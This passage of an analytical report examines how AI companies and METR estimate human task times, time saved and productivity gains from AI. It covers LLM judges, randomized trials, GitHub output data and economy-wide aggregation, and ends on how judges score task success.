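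METR gave the judge far more detailed instructions than Anthropic had. The judge was to count only work the user accepted. Abandoned requests, failed attempts and time spent configuring the agent counted as zero. If the agent introduced a trivial bug and fixed it, the judge was to ignore the repair, since an experienced engineer would not have made the mistake. If the agent wrote a long design document, the judge was to estimate the time needed to arrive at the design but not the time to write it up at that length, so that needless length would not raise the estimate.

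METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one person estimated another eight from only the code changes and issue descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation on a log scale (r_log) was 0.83.

METR noted that 0.83 is higher than both figures from the JIRA test, 0.67 for developers and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude. But the figures measure different things, because Anthropic compared estimates with recorded hours, while METR compared a model's estimates with people's. If a staff member and GPT-5 both estimate three hours for a finished feature, they agree perfectly even if building it by hand would have taken eight. The staff members had also watched the agent do the work, which may have made it look easier than it was.

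The sample is small too. A standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 on 34 cases runs from about 0.68 to 0.91, and the real uncertainty is larger because so few people supplied the estimates. The spread of tasks matters as well. If s is the spread of true log times and e is the spread of a judge's errors on the same scale, and the errors are unrelated to the true times, then

r_log = s / √(s² + e²).

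A judge that is typically off by a factor of two would score 0.71 on tasks whose lengths typically vary by a factor of two and 0.93 on tasks whose lengths vary by a factor of six, even though its errors would be just as large in both cases. Part of the difference between 0.83 and 0.46 could therefore come from the choice of tasks.

In most of the 34 cases the judge's time was longer than the person's. METR suggests several reasons:

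- The judge tends to count a task as successful when the user closes the session without complaining.
- Staff do work they specialize in, so they are faster than a generic experienced engineer.
- The judge reads each session separately. If the user undoes the work in a later session, or starts again because the first attempt failed, the judge can count the same work twice.
- People working with an agent often split a job into small steps that they would skip if they were working alone, and the judge has trouble leaving those out.

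The effect of specialization depends partly on how the unaided person is defined, since a generic engineer might need longer than a specialist. But failed and repeated sessions add hours for output that nobody kept, and better estimates of each session wouldn't remove those hours. To exclude them, the judge would have to see a whole day or project at once.

METR also found that, for one staff member, the number of lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimated minutes. This supports the estimates less than it appears to, because the judge reads the code changes when it makes them. Its estimates would correlate with the amount of code to some extent even if the amount of code were a poor guide to time.

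METR ran a stronger check after Anthropic opened its data to outside researchers. It studied Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026 and compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, which are a better standard than staff members' estimates. According to Anthropic's summary of the early results, Claude's estimates correlated with the developers' actual times. But the summary gives no coefficient, so the correlation could be weak or strong, and no information about whether the estimates were too long or compressed into too narrow a range.

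### Estimates by other models

Compression also occurs in models other than Claude. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 estimate the time people need for tasks in two benchmarks. The models received more help than Claude had on the tickets: full task descriptions, background on the project or competition, and reference examples covering the expected range of difficulty.

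The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real software issues, which annotators had sorted into four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Even with full descriptions and reference examples, both models still gave times in a narrow range, which separated the longer bands poorly. The second benchmark, Cybench, consists of security puzzles from hacking competitions. The models got the general order right but consistently gave times that were too long. Part of that excess may be because Cybench records how long the first solvers needed, and a typical expert would be slower.

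Liu and colleagues proposed a different method, in which no model estimates any times. It infers the human time for a task from which models manage to solve it. They describe the chance that model j solves task i as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all three from a large table of successes and failures. Liu and colleagues then took 170 tasks with human times from METR and fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time. The line accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as many human minutes. With that line, a task's difficulty for models can be converted into a predicted human time.

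On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded time, a far higher share than for Gemini's and GPT's estimates. The test excluded puzzles that no model had solved, so it covered only the easier part of the benchmark. The predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation in recorded times. Most estimates can be within a factor of two while many pairs of tasks are still in the wrong order.

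The straight line may not fit tasks of every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 human minutes, meaning that tasks at the two ends of that range were almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, the number of models that solve a task gives little indication of whether it takes a person three minutes or twenty. Many chatbot requests, such as rewriting an email or drafting a short quiz, probably involve work that would take a person about that long.

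The method also needs many models to attempt the same task, and a way to check each attempt. The teacher's conversation happened once and has no answer key. A company could still test a judge on tasks with inferred times, at least longer ones, before running it on transcripts.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared models' forecasts of how long they would take to complete 68 tasks with the time they actually took. GPT-5's forecasts were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times, often because the models predicted minutes for work that they finished in seconds. They seem to have given human times instead of their own. Training data contain a great deal about how long people take, but a model has no access to its own processing speed, which depends on hardware it cannot observe. Its errors about its own speed are therefore poor evidence that it misjudges how long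 work would take a person.

### Which person, and who timed them

How long a task would take a person depends on the person. Anthropic specifies a competent professional who already has the relevant context. METR's coding judge estimates the time for an experienced engineer. The 170 times used in BRIDGE came from people who knew the field but not the particular task, so they had to spend time familiarizing themselves with it. A developer who has maintained a program for six years could reasonably work on it several times faster than any of these people.

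*WeirdML Time Horizons* measures AI progress on machine-learning puzzles using human times estimated by language models. Its reference worker is a median AI researcher working without AI. The paper points out that METR timed professional contractors with about five years' experience, and let them use language models on some tasks. Help from AI shortens the recorded times. Two studies can therefore report different hours for equally demanding work without either being wrong. Researchers should state the reference worker when they publish a figure, and shouldn't put figures with different reference workers on the same chart without adjusting them.

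Measured times have problems too. Much of the evidence on human times comes from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) explains in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR averages only the successful human attempts at each task and uses a rough estimate for tasks that no one completed. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter, since the people who gave up had also spent time on them. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

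Measurements also become scarcer as tasks get longer, because paying an expert for a forty-hour task is expensive and she may not finish. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), difficulty is still based on how long human testers take, but the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. The time for an open-ended task also depends on when the person decides the result is good enough.

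The same difficulty affects any result that groups tasks by how long they take people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents speed up the company's own research. It found that agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The judge in the table of three tasks estimates 180 minutes for a ten-hour job, so it would put that job in the two-to-four-hour group. If an estimator with the same fault had sorted OpenAI's tasks, the 46% would include results from much longer tasks and would understate how well agents do on tasks that really take two to four hours.

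Measured times for unaided work are also becoming harder to collect, while companies rely more on estimates of them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a METR experiment that began in August 2025 as a follow-up to the earlier trial. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those still willing to do tasks unaided may be the ones who gain least from AI, or may hold back the tasks where they would miss it most. Tracked times also became unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, because an hour spent supervising three jobs doesn't divide neatly among them.

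### Whether trends survive wrong levels

Anthropic suggests that its estimates are useful for comparing tasks and for "tracking changes over time", even though their absolute values are inaccurate. This can be true if the error is consistent, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy still shows whether its owner is losing weight.

For time estimates, the defense works if the errors are proportional and stay constant. If a judge always doubles the true time, growth from one hour to three appears as growth from two to six, which is still threefold. The defense fails if the judge compresses the differences between short and long tasks. In the equation above, a constant β of 0.5 turns a hundredfold increase in the true length of tasks into a tenfold one, so the estimated trend has the right direction but the wrong size. An analyst who knew β could correct the trend, but she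 would need tasks with known times to find it.

Changes in the mixture of tasks cause the same problem when the published figure is an average. Take the judge from the table, which estimates 20, 60 and 180 minutes for tasks that take 5, 60 and 600. Suppose 100 conversations in the first year consist of 80 emails, 15 quizzes and 5 courses. The true average is 43 minutes, and the judge reports 34. In the second year, the mixture shifts to 60 emails, 20 quizzes and 20 courses. The true average is now 135 minutes, and the judge reports 60. The true average grew 3.1-fold, but the published average grew only 1.8-fold. Although the judge gave the same estimate for each kind of task in both years, it reported an increase of 26 minutes per conversation when the true increase was 92, so it missed about 72% of the increase.

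There is some evidence that errors in the human times can affect trends less than levels. ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's time horizons under different assumptions about these errors. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time they took to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. BRIDGE also supports this, since its horizons doubled about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original work. However, the agreement is less independent than it looks because Liu and colleagues used METR's human times to set their scale.

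Both results depend on METR testing successive AI systems on largely the same tasks, so that an error in a task's human time affects every system that attempts it. Self-measurement lacks this feature, because Anthropic's conversations are new each time and change as the models improve and people hand over longer work. Even in METR's case, ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could alter the trend and that could not be tested with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which means that compression can also affect times measured with a clock.

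The errors also depend on which model acts as the judge. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated better with the recorded hours than Sonnet 4's did. If a new judge also compresses the range of times less, its estimates for the longest tasks will be higher even if people's work has stayed the same.

A company could test the assumption of constant errors by keeping a fixed set of tasks with known human times, spread evenly from minutes to days, and having each new judge estimate all of them before it assesses new conversations. If α and β stay steady from judge to judge, changes in the published hours are more likely to reflect changes in the work. The set would need enough long tasks to estimate β reliably at the top of the range, but human times are hardest to measure for those tasks.

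## Turning time estimates into time saved and productivity

To calculate the hours AI saved, a researcher needs to know how long the work took with AI as well as how long it would have taken without it. A transcript is not enough to measure the time with AI, because it records only messages, and people do much of the work around a conversation without sending any.

### The time spent with AI

For chats, Anthropic has Claude estimate from the transcript how many minutes the task took. Anthropic also asks it to consider time spent carrying out suggestions or running code outside the conversation, which Claude can't see. If the history teacher pastes her quiz into a document, fixes the layout and looks up three dates, Claude has to guess how long that took or leave it out. Anthropic names this outside work, especially checking Claude's output, as the most notable limit of its analysis.

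Anthropic's comparison with tracked hours tested only the unaided estimates, so there is no similar evidence for the estimates of time with AI. The averages in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), published in January, give some reason for caution. Claude estimated that software requests would take an average of 3.3 hours unaided and took 15.8 minutes with AI. For managing personal life, it estimated 1.8 hours and 14.7 minutes. The unaided estimate is 83% higher for software, but the estimate with AI is only 7% higher. People may spend about a quarter of an hour on a chat whatever the subject, but Claude could also be giving nearly the same estimate every time because it can't see work done outside the chat. Under either explanation, the difference in estimated savings between the two kinds of work comes almost entirely from the unaided estimates.

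In its study of Claude Code transcripts, METR estimated the time people spent from message timestamps instead of a model's guess. It counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. If the person was working in several sessions during the same window, METR counted the window once, so ten minutes spent supervising three agents counted as ten minutes rather than thirty.

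Suppose an engineer types messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:34. Two ten-minute windows contain messages, so the method counts twenty minutes. If she spent the gap reading the agent's code, the method misses about twenty minutes of work. If she typed one line at 9:34 and left for a meeting, it counts ten minutes for a few seconds of typing. The method at least uses a record of what she did, but it shares the main weakness of Claude's guess because it doesn't count any checking and finishing after the last message.

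### How far a 96% saving can shrink

Anthropic's most extreme example is curriculum development, close to what the history teacher was doing. Claude estimated that such tasks would take 4.5 hours unaided and that users finished them in 11 minutes. The saving is

1 − (time with AI / time without AI) = 1 − 11/270 = 96%.

Suppose the teachers also spend an hour outside the chat checking facts and adapting the material to their classes. Suppose the work would have taken them half as long as Claude estimated, an error no larger than the typical gap between METR's judge and its staff.

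| Assumptions | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saving | Time-savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's two estimates | 270 | 11 | 96% | 24.5 |
| One hour of outside work added | 270 | 71 | 74% | 3.8 |
| Unaided estimate halved as well | 135 | 71 | 47% | 1.9 |

The first correction lowers the time saved from 96% to 74%, which cuts the speedup from about 25 times to about four. Savings of 80%, 90% and 95% correspond to speedups of 5, 10 and 20 times, so small errors near the top of the percentage scale change the speedup a lot. The effect also depends on the length of the job. An extra hour barely changes the percentage saved on a forty-hour project, but it turns the saving on a forty-five-minute task into a loss.

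Anthropic reported a median time saving of 84% per conversation. Savings for most O*NET tasks fell between 50% and 95%, ranging from about 95% for compiling information from reports down to 20% for checking diagnostic images, which was below the usual range. Anthropic noted that randomized trials had typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that in one trial the work took longer with AI. It suggested that the trials may have tested older models, or that its own method misses time spent refining the output and returning to the same work in later sessions.

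Anthropic's averaging method also differs between editions. The average unaided time was 1.4 hours in the November 2025 study and 3.1 hours in the January 2026 report, though both samples date from around the same time. The earlier study took the median for each O*NET task before averaging, which limits the influence of very long jobs, while the later report averaged over all conversations. This difference probably explains much of the gap, so the figures don't show that people's tasks doubled in length.

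### Why time saved overstates productivity

METR divided its judge's estimates of unaided time by the time from the ten-minute windows and got time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven staff members. It also asked several of them, at the end of a workday or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made the work they did with it that day. Every answer was below the transcript-based estimate for that person, and most were below the estimate's 90% confidence interval.

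METR describes the factor as a "soft upper bound" on uplift, the true increase in a person's useful output, partly because the judge's estimates of unaided time tended to be too long. But even with perfect time estimates, task substitution and task selection would remain problems.

Task substitution means that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One METR staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them, accounting for about 47% of the estimated unaided time, would not have existed without AI. In a survey, Anthropic's own staff reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. If an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken sixteen by hand, the time-savings factor is 16, even if she would never have spent more than an hour on it. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks".

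Task selection means that people use AI mainly where they expect it to help, and transcripts leave out the rest of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a speedup factor of 4 and four hours in meetings with no speedup. Without AI, her work that day would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so the factor for the whole day is 20/8, or 2.5. Even that may be too high, because if she also split her day evenly between coding and meetings before she had AI, AI would shorten that earlier workday from eight hours to five, a factor of 1.6.

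Worker specialization also introduces error into the comparison. If the judge estimates that a generic engineer would need four hours for a job that a specialist would have done in two, the method gives the specialist a factor twice as large as her true one.

The staff member with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. The transcripts don't show whether running agents in parallel made this person more productive or made it easier to start low-value tasks.

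METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how far these definitions can diverge even when every time estimate is exactly right. In its example, an engineer has eight hours a day for writing documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so she needs some of each. She gets the most value by spending half her time on each, which yields 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

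| Measure | What it compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Time for her old workday, before and after AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | +67% |
| Uplift in value | Value of a day's work, after and before AI | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | Time for her new workday, before and after AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | +200% |

A judge reading transcripts estimates how long the work people now do with AI would have taken without it, so it measures the uplift on new tasks. A firm or a government usually wants the uplift in value instead. METR shows that the order in the table holds under simplifying assumptions, including that people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. If people overestimate how much AI helps, they may move toward tasks where it helps little, and the order can reverse.

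### What experiments can check

In METR's 2025 trial, developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which shows that people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The data come from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, and METR thinks developers were probably getting more speedup by early 2026. The trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

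METR (2026) ran a follow-up trial to measure how the effect had changed, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved.

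Besides the developers who refused to take part, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand, so the trial could not measure that tenfold saving. Another developer completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

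The trial therefore missed tasks where AI helps most, which transcripts overrepresent. If researchers applied both methods to the same people in the same month, the true effect might lie between the two results. METR has suggested checking transcript estimates against a randomized trial, but such trials have become hard to run, as the follow-up trial shows.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided asking anyone to work without AI by randomly assigning participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

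Because everyone had the same task, nobody could switch to an easier one or hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the 1.8 is the gain from using Fable instead of Opus 4.6, so it would have to be multiplied by the uplift from Opus 4.6 to give the gain over working without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, on which progress is easy to measure. Its working times could help test estimates of time with AI, and a judge's estimates of work done, based on the transcripts, should show the Fable group progressing faster. The pilot can't test estimates of how long the task would take without AI, since nobody did it that way.

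Surveys avoid the practical problems of trials but depend on people's impressions. In May 2026, METR reported that 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but it gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, a document describing the model and its safety tests, reported a fourfold productivity increase based on a staff survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes taking that figure at face value and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

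The wording of the question could account for much of this gap. Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings of uplift. One is how much slower the company would have been at last week's work without AI. Another is how much faster its employees would have to work, at everything including meetings, for the company to be equally well off without AI. An employee could reasonably answer 4 to the first question and 1.5 to the second, because last week's work included things she did only because AI made them quick. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about the survey, not even what it asked employees.

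### From tasks to the whole economy

Anthropic's best-known productivity figure comes from adding up savings across US occupations. It uses Hulten's theorem, an economic result that weights the efficiency gain on each task by that task's share of the economy. In Anthropic's version,

total gain = Σₒ wₒ Σᵢ sₒᵢ ln(Tᵢ / Aᵢ),

where wₒ is occupation o's share of all US wages, sₒᵢ is the share of that occupation's working time spent on task i, Tᵢ is the time the task takes without AI, and Aᵢ is the time with AI. Anthropic obtains the numbers as follows:

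1. Claude matches each conversation to an O*NET task.
2. Claude estimates the time with and without AI. Tasks that don't appear in the sample count as having no gain.
3. Claude estimates how many hours a week a typical worker in each occupation spends on each task. It sees only the job title and the task list, and the prompt tells it not to worry about the total, because Anthropic rescales the hours afterwards. For programmers, Claude gave 23% of working time to writing and maintaining code.
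4. Anthropic weights the occupations with official statistics on employment and wages.
5. Anthropic spreads the total gain over ten years, its assumption for how long AI takes to reach universal adoption.

METR's simplified version shows roughly where the result comes from. The tasks that people regularly bring to Claude make up about 11% of the economy when weighted by wages, and Claude estimates that it cuts the time they take by 80%, a fivefold speedup. The total productivity gain is then 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. This would double US productivity growth, which has been about 1.8% a year since 2019.

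Claude provides four of the inputs: the task matches, the unaided times, the times with AI and the division of the working week among tasks. The task lists, employment counts and wages come from elsewhere. The ten-year period and universal adoption are assumptions. Because one model provides all four inputs, their errors may be related. For example, if Claude treats teaching as mostly lesson planning, it might both match too many conversations to that task and assign too much of a teacher's week to it.

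Taking the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the times but doesn't eliminate it. If the true factor were 2.5 instead of 5, METR's version would give about 1.0 point a year. For the curriculum example, ln(T/A) falls from 3.2 with Claude's estimates to 0.64 after both corrections, so the task would contribute a fifth as much to the total.

The calculation also applies the savings in the sampled conversations to all work under the same O*NET task. METR thinks this makes the estimate too high. Suppose a teacher spends four hours a week on lesson planning. She spends one hour writing worksheets, which AI makes five times faster, and three working out what her class has failed to understand, which AI doesn't speed up. Only the worksheets appear in the transcripts. Applying the fivefold worksheet speedup to all four hours would suggest she saves 3.2 hours a week, but she saves only 0.8.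 METR points out that substitution within O*NET tasks could make the real gain in value arbitrarily small, however fast the observed tasks become.

Appel and colleagues addressed two other objections. The first is that Claude sometimes fails, so they multiplied each task's time saving by its success rate. Claude also scores success, so this adds a fifth input from the model. The second is that speeding up some parts of a job may do little if other parts hold it back, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but still has to teach them.

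Economists describe this second effect with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The original calculation sets it to 1. If the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements and the slow ones become bottlenecks. If it is above 1, workers can gain more by shifting toward the tasks AI speeds up.

| Assumptions | Added US productivity growth, percentage points a year |
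|---|---|
| Original calculation | 1.8 |
| Savings reduced for failures | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks are complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Complements, and savings reduced for failures | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks are substitutes (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The ranges reflect differences between chats and API traffic. Adjusting for success rates alone lowers the estimate by a third for chats, to 1.2, and by nearly half for API traffic, to 1.0.

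Appel and colleagues introduced the success adjustment partly to answer the criticism that workers have to check AI output, but the adjustment doesn't include checking time. The average chat took an estimated 15.4 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, which saves about 171 minutes. Multiplying by the 67% success rate reduces the saving to 114 minutes. But if a third of the answers are wrong and the user can't tell which, she has to check them all. At half an hour per check, the saving falls to 84 minutes.

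Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. Anthropic assumed AI capabilities would stay at their late-2025 level for ten years, but models have already improved a great deal since then. The calculation also leaves out any speedup of scientific research or gain from firms reorganizing around AI. Anthropic presented the 1.8 points as an exercise based on current usage, not a prediction.

### How much of the speedup reaches finished products

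Another way to estimate productivity is to count output instead of time. Software is a convenient case because developers leave records at each stage of their work. They save sets of changes as commits, propose them to a project as pull requests, and publish new versions as releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-adopters would be less reliable, because many non-adopters may be using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

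| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Measuring productivity by lines of code would show a seventeenfold gain, but releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages where people still do much of the work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated output and the human effort that follows it, well below the 0.5 in Appel and colleagues' pessimistic case. Although the first elasticity describes successive stages of making software and the second describes separate tasks within an occupation, the result suggests that bottlenecks can be severe even in the field where AI has advanced furthest.

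The effect shrinks further after software is released. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in total usage during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, which could account for much of the benefit.

Results from a single company need similar care. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a mid-sized software company over the two years surrounding its order to double output with AI. The company supplied AI tools without usage limits and encouraged experimentation, so the study treats its observed effects as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry. Output counts are also a weaker guide to the value of people's work when managers have ordered them to raise those counts.

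More direct evidence on model quality comes from a US export control directive that cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on June 12, 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. During the suspension, most of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. When they had Fable 5, the share of their pull requests merged (accepted into a project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

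That share could hardly have risen much, because most pull requests were already merged. In a sample of about 2,000, the person who wrote the change did the merging in 95% of merges, so a merge mainly shows that the developer considered the work finished. Hua's count of merged pull requests per week has no upper limit. Around other model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

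This does not necessarily conflict with METR's speedup of 1.8 between models, because METR's pilot compared Fable 5 with an older version of Opus on a task that left room for improvement. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the previous model could already do. Merge counts can also miss time savings. For example, a developer who finishes the same five pull requests by Wednesday and spends Thursday on something else has saved time without merging more.

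### What eight times more code means at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures on its own work are similarly hard to interpret. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out what this implies for each employee's research output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

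Kwa starts with a simple model in which research output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and discussing results. If researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, then

uplift = M^β.

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa shows that the estimated gain in total output barely depends on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers move time away from coding because other work holds them back. To still merge eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times faster, and the time this frees raises total output 2.75-fold. If they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding at only 4.8 times the old speed, and total output rises 2.91-fold. The amount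 of code merged constrains the estimate more than coding speed alone would because it already reflects how people chose to divide their time.

Kwa's estimate depends more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa then gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, using a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Researchers may also write code that adds little to their research, or spend extra time coding because it has become more fun.

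Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person had already reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of 2025, when he thinks AI wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters, it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, though newer models didn't become much wordier. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents.

The GitHub results give a reason for more caution. Lines of code rose 17.3-fold, which the square-root formula would convert to an uplift of about 4.2, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. The comparison shows how badly the formula can mislead when extra lines are worth less than the old ones. It can't show that Kwa's figure is wrong, because Anthropic's researchers differ from GitHub developers and releases are an incomplete measure of value. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimate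 0.25 for software production.

Part of the dispute is over what the uplift applies to. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. That can be true even if each researcher produces more than twice as much, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speedup of research and development is the labor uplift raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the factor by which computing power grows, raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a labor uplift of 2.83 speeds up research and development by a factor of only 1.77.

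The uplift required for a doubling is therefore a major point of disagreement. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If that refers to the fourfold gain in the staff survey, the threshold would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research puts the threshold at around fivefold, after allowing for progress from larger training runs.

In a later assessment at Anthropic, METR instead measured how fast the company's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Measuring results avoids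 having to decide what a line of code is worth, but benchmarks with clear answers may show faster progress than open-ended work.

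## Scoring success and testing whether the judge favors itself

Estimates of time saved assume that the AI did the work properly. If half the dates in the history teacher's quiz are wrong, she saved much less time than Claude estimated, and perhaps none. Anthropic therefore has Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. Anthropic has used the results to lower its productivity forecast, compare new and experienced users, and estimate how much of each occupation's work Claude can do.

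Claude is grading work by Claude, so it may grade too generously. Recent research suggests that models favor their own work less than earlier studies implied. A bigger problem is that a judge often can't tell when work has failed, which raises the measured success rate as favoritism would.

### What counts as success

Anthropic measures success by having Claude answer yes or no to whether Claude completed the task. To develop this measure, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, which they could read because the users had sent feedback on them. Claude's answers matched the researcher's ratings better when the question was simple than when it was detailed. Having Claude write out its reasoning first didn't help enough to justify keeping that step, so Claude answers directly. The test didn't include chats from users who sent no feedback,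 which may be harder to judge.

METR published the full instructions it gave GPT-5 for judging Claude Code sessions. The main rules are these:

| What the user does | How the judge counts the work |
|---|---|
| Says "looks good" or "thanks" and changes the subject | Success |
| Asks for a next step that builds on the work | Success |
| Changes the subject without complaining | Success |
| Says "that's wrong", "try again" or "fix this" | Failure |
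| Rejects the work or asks to undo it | Failure |
| Is confused by incorrect output | Failure |
| Asks a clarifying question | Not a failure, unless a sign of failure follows |

All of these rules concern the user's reaction, not the work itself. This is partly reasonable, because the user knows what she wanted and may have tried the result. GPT-5 also had little else to base a score on, since it saw only summaries of everything except code. But a user's reaction is useful evidence only if she has noticed whatever is wrong.

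### Users who leave without a word

Many conversations end without the user saying whether the work succeeded. METR's judge tended to score these as successes, and its instructions may have encouraged this. In one example from the instructions, the agent visibly fails before the user quits, and METR tells the judge to count that as a failure. In another, the session ends right after the agent has implemented something. METR counts the work as done even though the user doesn't react, which could lead a model to treat silence as approval.

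METR didn't separately test the judge's success verdicts. The judge's leniency can't be self-preference, because GPT-5 is an OpenAI model and was judging work by Claude. Switching to a judge from another company therefore wouldn't necessarily fix the leniency.

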